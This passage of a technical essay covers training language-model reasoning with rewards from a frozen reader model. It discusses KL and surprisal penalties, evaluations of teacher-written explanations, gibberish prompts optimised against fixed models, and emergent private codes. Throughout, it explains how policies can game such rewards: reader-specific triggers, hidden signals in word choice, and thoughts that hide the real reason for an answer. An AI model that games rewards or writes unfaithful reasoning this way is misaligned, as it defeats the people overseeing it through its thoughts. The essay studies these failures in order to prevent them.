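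Readers of different strengths are hard to combine. In the example with weak, middling and strong readers, averaging the likelihood gains gives the weak reader the most influence, because its gains vary the most. Taking the minimum gives the strong reader too much influence. Its gain cannot exceed ln(1/0.80), or 0.22 nats, so once a thought gains more than that with the other two readers, further improvements for them don't raise the score. If the developer takes the minimum of the log-probabilities instead, the weak reader determines the score of all three thoughts. The no-thought term, which cancels in GRPO with a single reader, can therefore change the ranking when the developer takes a minimum over several readers.

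When several readers' scores are averaged, choosing readers of similar strength for the task but from different model families works better than standardizing each reader's scores within the group. Standardizing gives all readers equal weight, but it also magnifies the noise from a strong reader whose scores barely differ between the thoughts.

It is unclear how much extra protection this gives. In the transfer experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, the rankings produced by three small models, Phi, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-3-7B, had an average correlation of 0.86, although the models came from different organizations. This could mean that useful reasoning is useful to almost any reader, or that small models share many weaknesses. The rankings also compare 12 models by their average output, and none of the 12 had been trained to score well with these readers. During training, the readers' scores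 would have to agree on different thoughts about the same problem, including odd ones that the policy wrote because they scored well.

### Who answers in use

After training, either the reader or the policy can give the final answer. If the reader does, the reward measures something close to how well the system will work in use. In VR-CLI, for example, the policy plans the chapter and the frozen generator writes it. The reward is still an approximation, because during training the reader scores a known answer instead of writing its own, but a thought that helped it predict good answers should usually also help it write them.

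The reader doesn't have to be as strong as the policy. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, even the weakest models given explicit reasoning came close to the original writer's accuracy. *CoT-X* found that a 32-billion-parameter writer paired with a 7- to 14-billion-parameter reader kept much of the accuracy of two 32-billion-parameter models. On the study's hardware, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also generated text more than three times as fast as the largest ones. But the policy is trained to write for a particular reader. If the developer later replaces that reader with a newer model, the old reward no longer shows how well the thoughts work for the new one.

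Training raises $p_\phi(y \mid x, z)$, the reader's probability of the target, but if the policy answers, users receive answers drawn from $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$, the policy's own distribution. A clear thought will often raise the target's probability under both, but the reward doesn't require it to. For example, a policy that can immediately recall that 47 × 86 is 4,042 may still write down the two partial products because the reader can't get the answer without them. The thought is correct and easy to follow, but deleting it wouldn't change the policy's answer.

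This does no harm in arithmetic, but it matters more when people read thoughts to find out why a model gave an answer. A policy might choose a diagnosis because the prompt hints at what the doctor expects, then write about the symptoms because those convince the reader model. A person reading the thoughts would see a good case for the diagnosis and no mention of the hint.

Adding a reward for the policy's own correct answers, as R2IF does, helps keep those answers accurate, but it doesn't force the policy to rely on its thought, and it encourages private notes. A stricter option is to hide the question from the policy when it answers, so the thought is its only source. When the reader answers instead, the policy can affect the result only through what it writes, though the reader may still draw on its own knowledge and ignore much of the thought.

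## Keeping thoughts in language the reader expects

The likelihood gain rewards garbled text as much as clear steps if both help the reader equally.

Rewards for correct answers leave the same gap. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mix nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then give a coherent answer. How often this happens is uncertain. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different hosting company and got an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* found that strange reasoning usually also contained a little ordinary reasoning that solved the problem, so the strange text may not be a code.

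To discourage such text, a developer can add a second reward term that penalizes the policy for text to which a fixed language model assigns low probability.

### Surprisal and KL divergence

The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it:

$$s_t = -\log p_\phi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.9. If the frozen reader supplies these probabilities, the surprisal penalty needs hardly any extra computation, because the reader already processes every token of the thought before it reaches the target.

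*KL divergence* compares two models' probabilities for the same text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, p_\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) - \log p_\phi(z \mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reader measures how much more surprising the policy's thoughts are to the reader than to the policy, on average. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that software often estimates it token by token, from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

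Penalizing surprisal pushes the policy towards the most predictable wording, whereas penalizing KL divergence lets it vary its wording as much as the reader would. Suppose the reader gives "so" and "thus" a probability of one half each. A policy that uses both equally often has an average surprisal of 0.69 nats and a KL divergence of zero. If it always writes "so", the surprisal is still 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence rises to 0.69 nats.

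The direction of the divergence also matters. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that a divergence taken in this direction keeps the policy away from text to which the other model assigns low probability, but doesn't make it cover everything to which that model assigns high probability. The policy can still settle on one clear style with a modest penalty.

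### The cost of writing an unusual thought down

An efficient code gives common messages short descriptions and rare ones long descriptions. With a code built from the reader's probabilities, a text of probability $p$ takes about $-\ln p$ nats to write down. Sending a thought and then the target takes

$$-\log p_\phi(z \mid x) - \log p_\phi(y \mid x, z)$$

nats. The thought shortens the description of the target by exactly the likelihood gain, but the thought itself also has to be sent.

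Penalizing a thought by its full surprisal under the reader would be far too harsh. From a starting probability of 0.05, a thought can gain at most 3.0 nats, but a 100-token thought at 1.5 nats per token would be penalized 150 nats, so the best policy would write nothing. KL divergence avoids this by subtracting the policy's own surprisal from the reader's, so a policy that writes just as the reader would has no penalty, however long its thoughts are.

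*RAVR* (2025) derives a training objective of this form for a writer $q$ that has seen the answer:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The left side is the log-probability that a model reaches the answer through its own thoughts. The two sides are equal when $q$ is the model's own distribution over thoughts, reweighted towards those that lead to the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea and gives $q$ a hint about the answer.

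For a policy that hasn't seen the target, a weight $\lambda$ on the KL term determines how much extra reward an improbable thought needs. At the optimum, any two thoughts $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log \frac{p_\phi(a)}{p_\phi(b)} + \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\lambda}$$

where $r$ is the expected likelihood gain. Suppose a trigger gains 3 nats and a plain thought 2, but the reader finds the trigger 50 nats less probable. With a weight of 0.1, the extra reward is worth only 10 nats, so the trigger remains extremely rare. With a weight of 0.01 it is worth 100 nats, and the trigger dominates.

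### Reinforcement Learning Teachers

*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) combines a penalty of this kind with a separate reader to produce explanations for training other models. The policy, called the teacher, sees a question and its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. The reader then receives the question and the explanation, and assigns probabilities to the solution.

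The reward is $r^{\text{SS}} - 3\,r^{\text{KL}}$, where

$$r^{\text{SS}} = \operatorname{avg}_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t}) + 0.01\,\min_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

$$r^{\text{KL}} = \operatorname{avg}_t D_t + 0.01\,\max_t D_t$$

and $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions of the explanation's next token. The teacher makes its prediction with the solution in view, while the reader has only the question and the explanation so far. The averages stop long texts from earning or losing more reward just because they are long. The minimum adds a little weight to the solution token that the reader predicts worst, and the maximum does the same for the biggest leap in the explanation. The team chose the weights so that all the parts started out at roughly the same size.

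With $r^{\text{SS}}$ alone, the teacher's best strategy is to copy out the solution. Unlike an ordinary policy, the teacher runs no risk of stating a wrong answer. The KL term heavily penalizes copying wherever the solution gives the teacher information that the reader couldn't have predicted. If an explanation of 47 × 86 opens with "4,042", the teacher assigns that number a high probability and the reader assigns it a low one, so the penalty is large. If the explanation gives 3,760 and 282 first, the reader can add them, and the penalty for "4,042" is small.

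The reader's weights evidently stayed fixed, since Cetin and colleagues list training both models together as an extension they haven't tried. Sakana AI, where they work, also describes using a single model in both roles as a future idea. The teacher and reader both came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The teacher started from that model, and the reader was a version that Bespoke Labs had fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Before reinforcement learning, the teacher was also briefly fine-tuned on Bespoke Labs' examples.

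Training ran for 125 steps. Each step used 1,024 explanations, 64 for each of 16 problems, so the teacher trained on about 2,000 of the nearly 17,000 mathematics and coding problems available. Generating text took more than 90% of the training time, so the reader accounted for only a small part of it.

### What the teachers' explanations achieved

The trained teacher then explained every problem in the set, and the team fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these explanations. The table compares these students with others trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the same problems, after another model had cleaned up that reasoning. It also includes students of two teachers trained with parts of the reward removed. AIME and MATH contain competition math problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and all numbers are percentages.

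| Source of the explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tidied | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Teacher, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Teacher, no minimum or maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Teacher, no KL term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |

Without the KL term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, its explanations became much shorter, and its students did worse than the model they started from. This 15-point drop is the clearest result in the paper. The lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is less certain, because the difference on AIME is one problem out of 30 and each student answered each problem only once.

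Removing the minimum and maximum terms harmed the students less, but the explanations became almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's and full of restatements. With the full reward, they were 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's. The team's explanation is that when only the average counts, extra easy tokens dilute the penalty for a difficult step. Adding tokens can't lower the maximum and may raise it.

The explanations also worked for students other than the one that scored them. Qwen students with 32 billion parameters averaged 73.2% after training on them, against 71.5% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For these students, the team generated up to 16 explanations per problem to find one within the length limit. On a coding benchmark, 7B students trained on the explanations did slightly worse than those trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (34.6% against 36.1%). Without further training, the teacher also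 wrote explanations for countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Students trained on them outperformed a model trained directly on the puzzle by reinforcement learning.

In another test, the team took 16 explanations per problem from the teacher before reinforcement learning, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. Rank and student performance had a correlation above 0.89, so the reward does identify useful training material. The test doesn't show whether an unrelated frozen reader could use the explanations immediately, because the students were all Qwen models and learned from the explanations by fine-tuning.

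A writer that is given the solution may also refer to it in its thoughts, a problem that an ordinary policy doesn't have. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) studies a teacher that guides a student token by token and sees a diagram of the reasoning steps that the student never sees. Where the two models disagreed sharply, the researchers let the teacher continue the text, and some continuations explicitly mentioned the diagram. The paper concludes that the teacher's guidance consists more of shortcuts than of corrections.

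### Whose expectations should set the charge

Most reinforcement learning of language models that uses a KL penalty measures it against the policy's starting point or a later copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) finds that the penalty stabilizes training and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards. But the penalty can dominate as the policy moves away from the reference, so the method occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its reference regularly. A moving reference, like a reader that follows the policy, slows drift in the policy's language but doesn't limit the total drift.

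If the reader is a frozen copy of the policy and sees the same prompt, the reader's distribution and the policy's starting distribution are identical. With any other reader, it matters whether training penalizes distance from the starting policy or text to which the reader assigns low probability. Penalizing distance from the starting policy preserves the policy's existing habits, good or bad, and works even if the reader is poor at judging prose. Penalizing text the reader finds improbable targets triggers more directly, because it keeps the policy closer to text the reader has learned to interpret. Wang and colleagues' speaker, for example, exploited a listener that was overconfident about unfamiliar strings.

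Cetin and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that a penalty against the policy's own past can miss a shortcut that can be detected using the reader's expectations. Their teacher also had a standard KL penalty, with a weight of 0.04, against a copy of itself that they updated every 32 steps. The run without $r^{\text{KL}}$ apparently kept this penalty, and the teacher still learned to copy the solution. The comparison is imperfect because the reference changed during training and because a model with the solution in its prompt assigns copying a higher probability than one without it.

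If the reader comes from a different model family, per-token KL requires a conversion between tokenizers, but surprisal doesn't. Surprisal is summed over the reader's own tokens, then divided by the number of characters to make the penalty comparable between tokenizers.

Published weights for the KL penalty vary widely. BOW used no KL penalty, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* used 0.001 for its mathematics runs, and Markovian Transformers used 0.1. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since their effect depends on the scale of the reward and on whether the method averages or sums over tokens. A light penalty may only delay the collapse of a model's responses, as a weight of 0.005 generally did in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which trains models on signals such as their own confidence.

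### The two-reader example with a charge

In the earlier example with readers A and B, unreadable text that worked on both readers scored higher than the plain steps. Suppose that, under either reader, the average surprisal is 1.5 nats per token for the plain steps, 7 for the trigger and 6 for the unreadable text. The reward is now the likelihood gain minus 0.2 times the average surprisal.

| Thought | Charge | Score under A alone | Score under the mean | Score under the minimum |
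|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain steps | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.60 | 1.5 |
| Trigger specific to A | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.15 | −1.3 |
| Unreadable text that works on both | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.15 | 0.9 |

The plain steps now rank first in every column, though only narrowly under A alone. To rank first, they need a weight above 0.18 under A alone, above 0.10 under the mean, and above about 0.07 under the minimum. A second reader allows a smaller weight because it has already removed most of the trigger's advantage.

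The unreadable text wouldn't disappear at once. In a GRPO group with one thought of each kind, scored by the minimum, the advantages are about 0.94, −1.38 and 0.44, so training initially encourages the unreadable text as well. The unreadable text falls below the group's average only once the trigger has become rare.

Padding can also easily lower an average per token. Adding 900 tokens of stock phrases, at 0.5 nats of surprisal per token, to 100 tokens of the unreadable text lowers the average to 1.05, below that of the plain steps. If the padding doesn't weaken the effect on the readers, the score under the minimum is 1.89 and the unreadable text again scores highest. Summing the surprisals prevents this but favours very terse thoughts. A developer could instead penalize each thought by the surprisal of its most surprising stretch of, say, 50 tokens, which padding can't hide and a single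 rare name would barely affect.

### Fluent shortcuts and useful surprises

A thought can be entirely predictable in style and still give the reader little to reason from. In "The answer is 4,042", only the number is surprising. In a longer thought, the number adds little to the average surprise, and if the right partial products come first, the number is predictable too. The penalty on surprising text therefore does little to discourage stated answers when the policy hasn't seen the target, and may even favour them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards agreement with the majority of a model's own answers. It shows that a KL penalty summed over tokens favours changing only the final answer, because changes throughout the reasoning would be penalised at every step.

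Fluent steps can also be false. The invented nursing degree in the thought about Mary would have low surprisal under a reader that lacked the passage. A policy can also encode private notes in ordinary word choices. If "so" and "thus" are equally likely, using one as a private signal adds nothing to the surprisal and at most 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, which is negligible across a long thought.

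A heavy penalty on surprising tokens also discourages some of the most useful ones. A reader that can't multiply 47 by 80 in one pass will find "3,760" improbable even though it is correct. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) proposes a measure to predict how well a student model learns from another model's reasoning. The measure worked better when it used only the 30% of tokens with the highest surprisal, which suggests that those tokens matter most for learning. This result concerns training a student, not scoring a target with a frozen reader, but it is evidence against treating all surprise as a defect. The measure also uses each token's rank among the student's candidates, because an improbable token can still be one of the student's top choices.

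*Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that high surprisal doesn't mean a student is incapable of producing a token, and it adjusts surprisal for how uncertain the student was at that point. A penalty based on this adjusted surprisal would spare a policy that picks one of many reasonable ways to begin a proof, but not one that uses a strange word where the reader had a clear prediction. It would also penalize "3,760" if the reader confidently predicted a different number. A policy that discovers a better method than the reader has learned will usually write some steps that contradict the reader's predictions, and a large enough penalty weight will train the policy to stop writing them.

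## What happens to text optimised against a fixed model

Unreadable text that helps more than one reader, like the text that helped both A and B in the earlier hypothetical example, does exist. Researchers who searched for short texts that steer a fixed language model often ended up with gibberish, and the gibberish often works on other models too.

### Gibberish prompts from reinforcement learning

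A prompt is text that accompanies a model's input and steers its output. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to write prompts of two or five tokens for language models whose weights stayed fixed. The policy was a frozen copy of distilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, with one small trainable layer added just before the step that chooses the next token.

One task was to classify short texts by sentiment or topic. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, read each text with the prompt and filled in a blank with a word such as "great" or "terrible". With 16 training examples per category, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people and 69.5% for retraining RoBERTa itself.

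The other main task was to reverse the sentiment of online reviews while keeping their content. One of the best prompts for this was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The prompts for this task had an average perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the prompts' tokens were less probable on average than if it had rated every token equally likely. When the team restricted the policy to fluent text, the perplexity fell to 82, but the score for keeping the content fell from 72.1 to 52.4 out of 100.

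Deng and colleagues then tested two-token prompts on models that had not been used to train the prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent on film reviews, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model the prompts were trained for | Tested on RoBERTa-large | Tested on GPT-2-large |
|---|---:|---:|
| DistilRoBERTa | 77.2 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.7 | 78.8 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82.5 | 75.4 |
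| GPT-2-small | 86.7 | 83.8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 90.5 | 85.5 |
| GPT-2-large | 87.8 | 88.1 |

A human-written prompt scored 82.8% on RoBERTa-large, and prompts trained for four of the six other models scored higher. Three of those four were GPT-2 models, which only continue text, whereas RoBERTa fills in blanks. Many of these prompts would therefore have passed a check by a held-out reader from another family.

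### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that has the same effect as an ordinary request. They gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a request such as "Describe the star formation process" and collected 100 answers, $y_1$ to $y_{100}$. Then they searched for the prompt $z$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} \log p_\phi(y_i \mid z)$$

This is the log-probability reward with a prompt in place of the thought, no other context, and 100 targets instead of one. The search method, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for each token, tries some of them and keeps the best.

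For the star formation request, the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". The answers were on average 4.4 nats less probable after this text than after the original request (assuming natural logarithms), and 16.3 nats less probable after "What leads to the creation of new stars?", a prompt GPT-4 suggested after seeing the answers. A likelihood reward would therefore score the gibberish far above this fluent question. It would give the original request the highest score, but only because the answers came from that request.

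The most successful searches started from GPT-4's fluent suggestions and still ended in gibberish, so starting in English does little to keep the text readable when a search can replace any token. Penalising improbable text worsened the match in 70% of cases. Restricting the search to common English tokens made little difference to the match, so the effect doesn't depend on unusual characters.

The team gave 100 of these prompts to 13 other models and asked GPT-4 to rate how well each response answered the original request. For 12 of the 13 models, more than half of the responses got the top rating. Google's Gemini Pro got it for 75 prompts, more than Vicuna itself (71), while GPT-4 got it for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for only 36. Many of the prompts still contain a word or two that hints at the request, such as "aerate soil" in one about gardening. This probably helps explain why the prompts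 work on other models, and it means people could guess some of the requests too.

It is unclear whether text optimised against one model transfers better to larger or smaller models. In a family of models that differ only in size, Melamed and colleagues found that such text transferred well from large to small and less well from small to large. Deng and colleagues found roughly the opposite, though they measured task accuracy instead of similarity to another prompt. A developer therefore can't count on a larger or smaller held-out reader to expose such text.

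### How models process optimised prompts

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) applied the same search to 17 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a tiny model on children's stories, with whole words as tokens, to make its optimised prompts easier to interpret. For this model, a sentence about Tom playing in the grass became a list of words beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ending with "dancers" and a full stop.

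When the team removed one token at a time, a single token usually mattered far more than the others, often the final punctuation mark. Ordinary prompts showed the same pattern. If thoughts behave like this, their last few characters could affect the reward more than they should, which is another reason to put fixed words between the thought and the target. The less influential tokens may still have some effect, however, because in the 2023 experiments, replacing a token with a marker for unknown text generally changed the output more for the gibberish than for the original prompts.

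Optimised prompts also contained rarer tokens than ordinary ones, so a penalty on surprisal should catch many of them. Another way to detect them is to examine the reader's internal activity. A simple classifier using a few internal values could distinguish optimised from ordinary prompts with high accuracy, even though both kinds produced similar outputs. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions for the two kinds were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few. The models evidently didn't translate the gibberish into English at the start and then process it normally.

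The team suggests using such a classifier to detect attacks on chat models. A developer could try using one on the thoughts a frozen reader receives, but a classifier trained on the results of this search might miss the text that a policy learns to write. The search takes so much memory and computing power that the experiments stopped at models with 3 billion parameters, and many frozen readers would be larger.

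### When the reader learns too

Prompt researchers mostly judge readability by looking at the text. Communication games allow a stricter test, because the text has to convey something specific and people can take the listener's place or compare the text with a correct version.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained the reader as well as the writer. One small network translated French captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned ordinary translation. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence. The second network trained on the same sentences, so how it interpreted the English also changed.

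BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. In one run, the first network wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions whose correct translation contained "child", and the second network still produced the German word for child. No training data linked the two words. This is a private code, the kind of relabelling that the symmetry argument allows. The networks were tiny and the reader trained directly on the targets, so the result doesn't show that the same would happen under RLP.

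Training only the reader, with the writer frozen, raised the German score to 22.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reader. Training the writer as well added only about 2 points and cut the English score by more than half. The team didn't run the opposite experiment, with a frozen reader and a learning writer.

Lee and colleagues also rewarded the first network for English to which a separate language model assigned a high probability. This raised the English score to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on what the language model had been trained on. Adding a reward for matching the picture raised it to between 23.7 and 26.2. With both rewards, the German score was about 28, higher than without them, so the private code wasn't the best solution to the task. Substitutions like "punk" were less frequent with only the fluency reward, and the team saw none with both.

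*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020), a follow-up, found the same pattern. Training both agents raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2.

### A fixed listener and human readers

The comparison by Lazaridou and colleagues described earlier fills this gap, with people as readers. Before using their fixed listener for training, they used it to test speakers trained with other listeners, as a developer would use a held-out reader. In that test, the fixed listener's accuracy predicted people's accuracy well. The table gives accuracy in percent on difficult picture pairs, for speakers trained with another listener and for speakers of the same types trained with the fixed one.

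| Type of speaker | Other listener: fixed listener's score | Other listener: people's score | Fixed listener: its own score | Fixed listener: people's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned, with KL penalty | 77 | 69 | 81 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned, while still learning captions | 71 | 71 | 80 | 68 |
| Picks a caption, first method | 81 | 81 | 93 | 86 |
| Picks a caption, second method | 84 | 86 | 88 | 87 |

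Training with the fixed listener raised the listener's score by 7 points on average, but people's scores by only 2. So a reader that judges text from other sources well can be a worse judge of a writer's text once the writer has trained with that reader.

People scored 77% to 78% with captions from an ordinary model that had never received a reward. With captions from the two speakers fine-tuned with the fixed listener, people scored 75% and 68%, although the listener itself did better than with the ordinary captions. The drop to 68% is unlikely to be chance. The other two speakers could only choose among 20 captions sampled from a frozen captioning model, and people did clearly better with their captions than with the ordinary ones. The speaker's degree of freedom therefore seems to matter even when the listener is fixed.

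The team didn't retrain the most interesting speaker with the fixed listener. That speaker, fine-tuned without a KL penalty, had degenerated into phrases such as "it is camping camping" when its listener learned alongside it. The team also didn't report how fluent the other speakers remained with the fixed listener. So we can't tell how much of the fine-tuned speakers' trouble communicating with people came from bad grammar and how much from words that no longer fitted the picture.

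### Captions for a frozen image model

*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. A GPT-2 captioner was fine-tuned with a reward from CLIP, a frozen model that measures how well a text fits an image. The captioner described one image, and CLIP scored 100 images, including that one, against the caption. The reward was the log-probability CLIP gave the right image, so it has the same form as a log-probability reward for thoughts.

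Training the captioner on images from the web raised CLIP's accuracy with its captions from 82.5% to 94.4%, compared with 81.6% for human-written captions. In a harder test with ten similar images, people chose correctly 47.6% of the time with captions from the trained captioner, 36.2% with captions from the untrained one, and 42.8% with human-written captions. The lead over human-written captions is less impressive than it looks, because those captions came from web pages and often made little sense on their own. Over 500 sets of images, the improvement from training is clear, but the lead over human-written captions is less certain.

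The trained captions became less similar to the human ones but more useful to people. They used more concrete words, especially colours, whereas the untrained captioner had written things like "digital art selected for the #". Some captions helped despite being wrong, such as one that mistook an animated figure for a bird but mentioned a pink nose, which helped people find the image.

It isn't obvious why this went better than Lazaridou and colleagues' fine-tuning. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, so it was probably harder to exploit than their small listener. The team also used a very low learning rate, which limits how far the captioner can move from ordinary language. Because the other 99 images were random, a plain description was usually enough for CLIP to pick out the right one. The team suggests alternating between several image models to discourage captions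 that score well with only one.

An earlier experiment gives a reason for caution, because model and human readers differed even on captions that nobody had optimised for a listener. *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) tested whether readers could use a caption to pick one of ten nearly identical frames from a video. A retriever based on CLIP picked the right frame 27.9% of the time with captions from an ordinary captioning model and 17.4% of the time with captions written by people. People were tested on a selection of cases where the retriever got half right with the machine captions. They got 12.8% right with those captions, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and 54.3% right with the human captions.

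The machine captions were plain English and often vague or inaccurate, such as "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it", but they contained clues that the retriever could use and people couldn't. The researchers don't know how the retriever used them, but the captioner also relied on CLIP to process images, so the two systems may have shared some quirks. Using a frozen copy of the policy as the reader carries the same risk. The captions contained these clues before any training with a reward, which could have strengthened them.

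### How closely thoughts resemble prompts

People may not be able to read a text that succeeds with several neural readers. However, training thoughts with a frozen reader doesn't necessarily turn them into gibberish. VR-CLI's plans and BOW's thoughts remained readable, and thoughts differ from prompts in two important ways.

Prompts and thoughts differ first in the information they have to contain. A prompt for classifying reviews is the same for every review, so it can't contain the answer for each one. It only gets the model to do the task, and the model works out which reviews are positive. A thought about 47 × 86 has to help with that particular product, and a short fixed string can't supply the partial products for every problem.

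Part of the likelihood gain can still come from a fixed string. Suppose every reference answer is a bare number, but the reader starts its answer with a number only 10% of the time and otherwise with a phrase such as "The answer". A string that raises that chance to 90% adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to the gain on every problem without helping to solve any. A developer can remove most of this incentive by telling the reader what form the answer should take, both with and without the thought.

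The second difference is that training finds text by sampling from the policy, whereas Melamed and colleagues used the reader's gradients to choose tokens. A five-token prompt with a perplexity of 254,000 has a probability of roughly $10^{-27}$ under GPT-2. If a policy wrote it that rarely, a run with 16 million thoughts would have about a $10^{-20}$ chance of sampling it.

However, Deng and colleagues found their prompts by reinforcement learning, without gradients from the task model. Their policy had a newly added layer just before its output, so it probably didn't begin by writing ordinary English. It needed only a few tokens and could try similar strings repeatedly on the same task. A policy that writes thoughts starts out fluent, writes hundreds of tokens at a time and faces a new problem at each step, so it is much harder for training to isolate the odd token that helped. Still, NOVER's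 policies sometimes drifted into garbled text.

Some training choices remove these differences. If a developer sends gradients through the reader, or uses token-level search to suggest thoughts, the policy's tendency to write English no longer limits which thoughts training can find. A high learning rate, a long run and no penalty for improbable text weaken that limit more gradually. A very short length limit makes a thought more like a prompt, because the policy has fewer tokens to get right and no room for explanations.

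The task also matters, because if every answer is A, B, C or D, the policy needs only four cues, and each can earn reward on a quarter of the problems. The cues needn't be readable, and training can refine them over thousands of examples, as it did with Deng and colleagues' prompts. The policy still has to work out which answer is right, so the cue would be a disguised form of that answer. Deng and colleagues also warn that rewarding the correct label's probability can produce prompts that favour one label whatever the input. Long and varied targets make both shortcuts harder.

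At the other extreme, a developer can leave the writer's weights unchanged and use the reader only to choose among sampled thoughts, as with the speakers that picked from 20 captions. The text stays as readable as the original model's, apart from any odd samples the reader happens to score highly, but the model never learns to produce better thoughts than it already could.

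## Testing whether the trained thoughts hold readable reasoning

After training, a high likelihood gain could come from clear steps, a stated answer, a trigger or text that only models can use. To find out which, a developer can start with the easiest test, scoring the thoughts with held-out readers. The developer can then remove the stated answers, delete, alter or reword the remaining steps, and measure the gain again. Finally, the developer can ask people to use the thoughts. All of these tests need problems that training didn't use.

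### Scoring with held-out readers

If a thought helps only the reader used in training, the policy has probably found a trigger for that reader. The best held-out readers come from other model families. The developer shouldn't use held-out readers' scores to choose between training runs, because those scores would then have influenced the result.

The gain may be smaller under a held-out reader even without a trigger, because that reader may be too weak to follow the steps or may already assign the target a high probability, which leaves little to gain. Solutions written by people provide a baseline. Suppose they keep 85% of their average gain when the held-out reader replaces the training reader. If the trained thoughts keep 83%, there is little sign of a trigger, but if they keep only 40%, there probably is one.

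Held-out readers also raise their scores for relevant text that contains no reasoning, such as a copied passage. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) controlled for this by comparing models' forecasts with copied excerpts. Several language models read part of a recent physics or mathematics paper up to the middle of an equation and forecast the rest. Two unrelated models, Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, then scored the real continuations of 1,363 equations, given the start of each equation and either a forecast or an excerpt of similar length from the preceding text. Every model's forecasts helped more than the excerpts under both scorers.

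As a stricter control, Ranard fine-tuned a scorer to predict continuations from the context alone, so that it was already adapted to how such papers usually continue. Forecasts from GPT-5.5 still did better than this control, but those from the weaker GPT-5.4 nano didn't. Some of GPT-5.4 nano's earlier advantage may therefore have come from preparing the scorer for the style of the text. Both controls would suit trained thoughts, especially BOW's, which often quote the whole passage. Ranard did no reinforcement learning, so the results can't show how far two readers' scores diverge once a policy is trained against one of them.

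The paper also describes a problem with raw log-probabilities. A forecast that matches the start of the real continuation makes the scorer more confident about the next token. If the continuation then uses different notation from the forecast, the scorer gives the real token a much lower probability than it would have without the forecast. Ranard limits this effect by raising any token probability below about 13.5% to that value. A developer can report gains with and without such a limit, because one surprising symbol may otherwise hide a useful thought.

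### Removing the stated answer

Suppose trained thoughts gain 2.4 nats on average under the training reader and 2.0 nats under a held-out reader. 83% of the gain remains under the held-out reader, which looks like a good result. The developer then removes the sentence stating the answer from each thought and scores the edited thoughts again.

| Version of the thought | Training reader | Held-out reader | Share kept |
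|---|---:|---:|---:|
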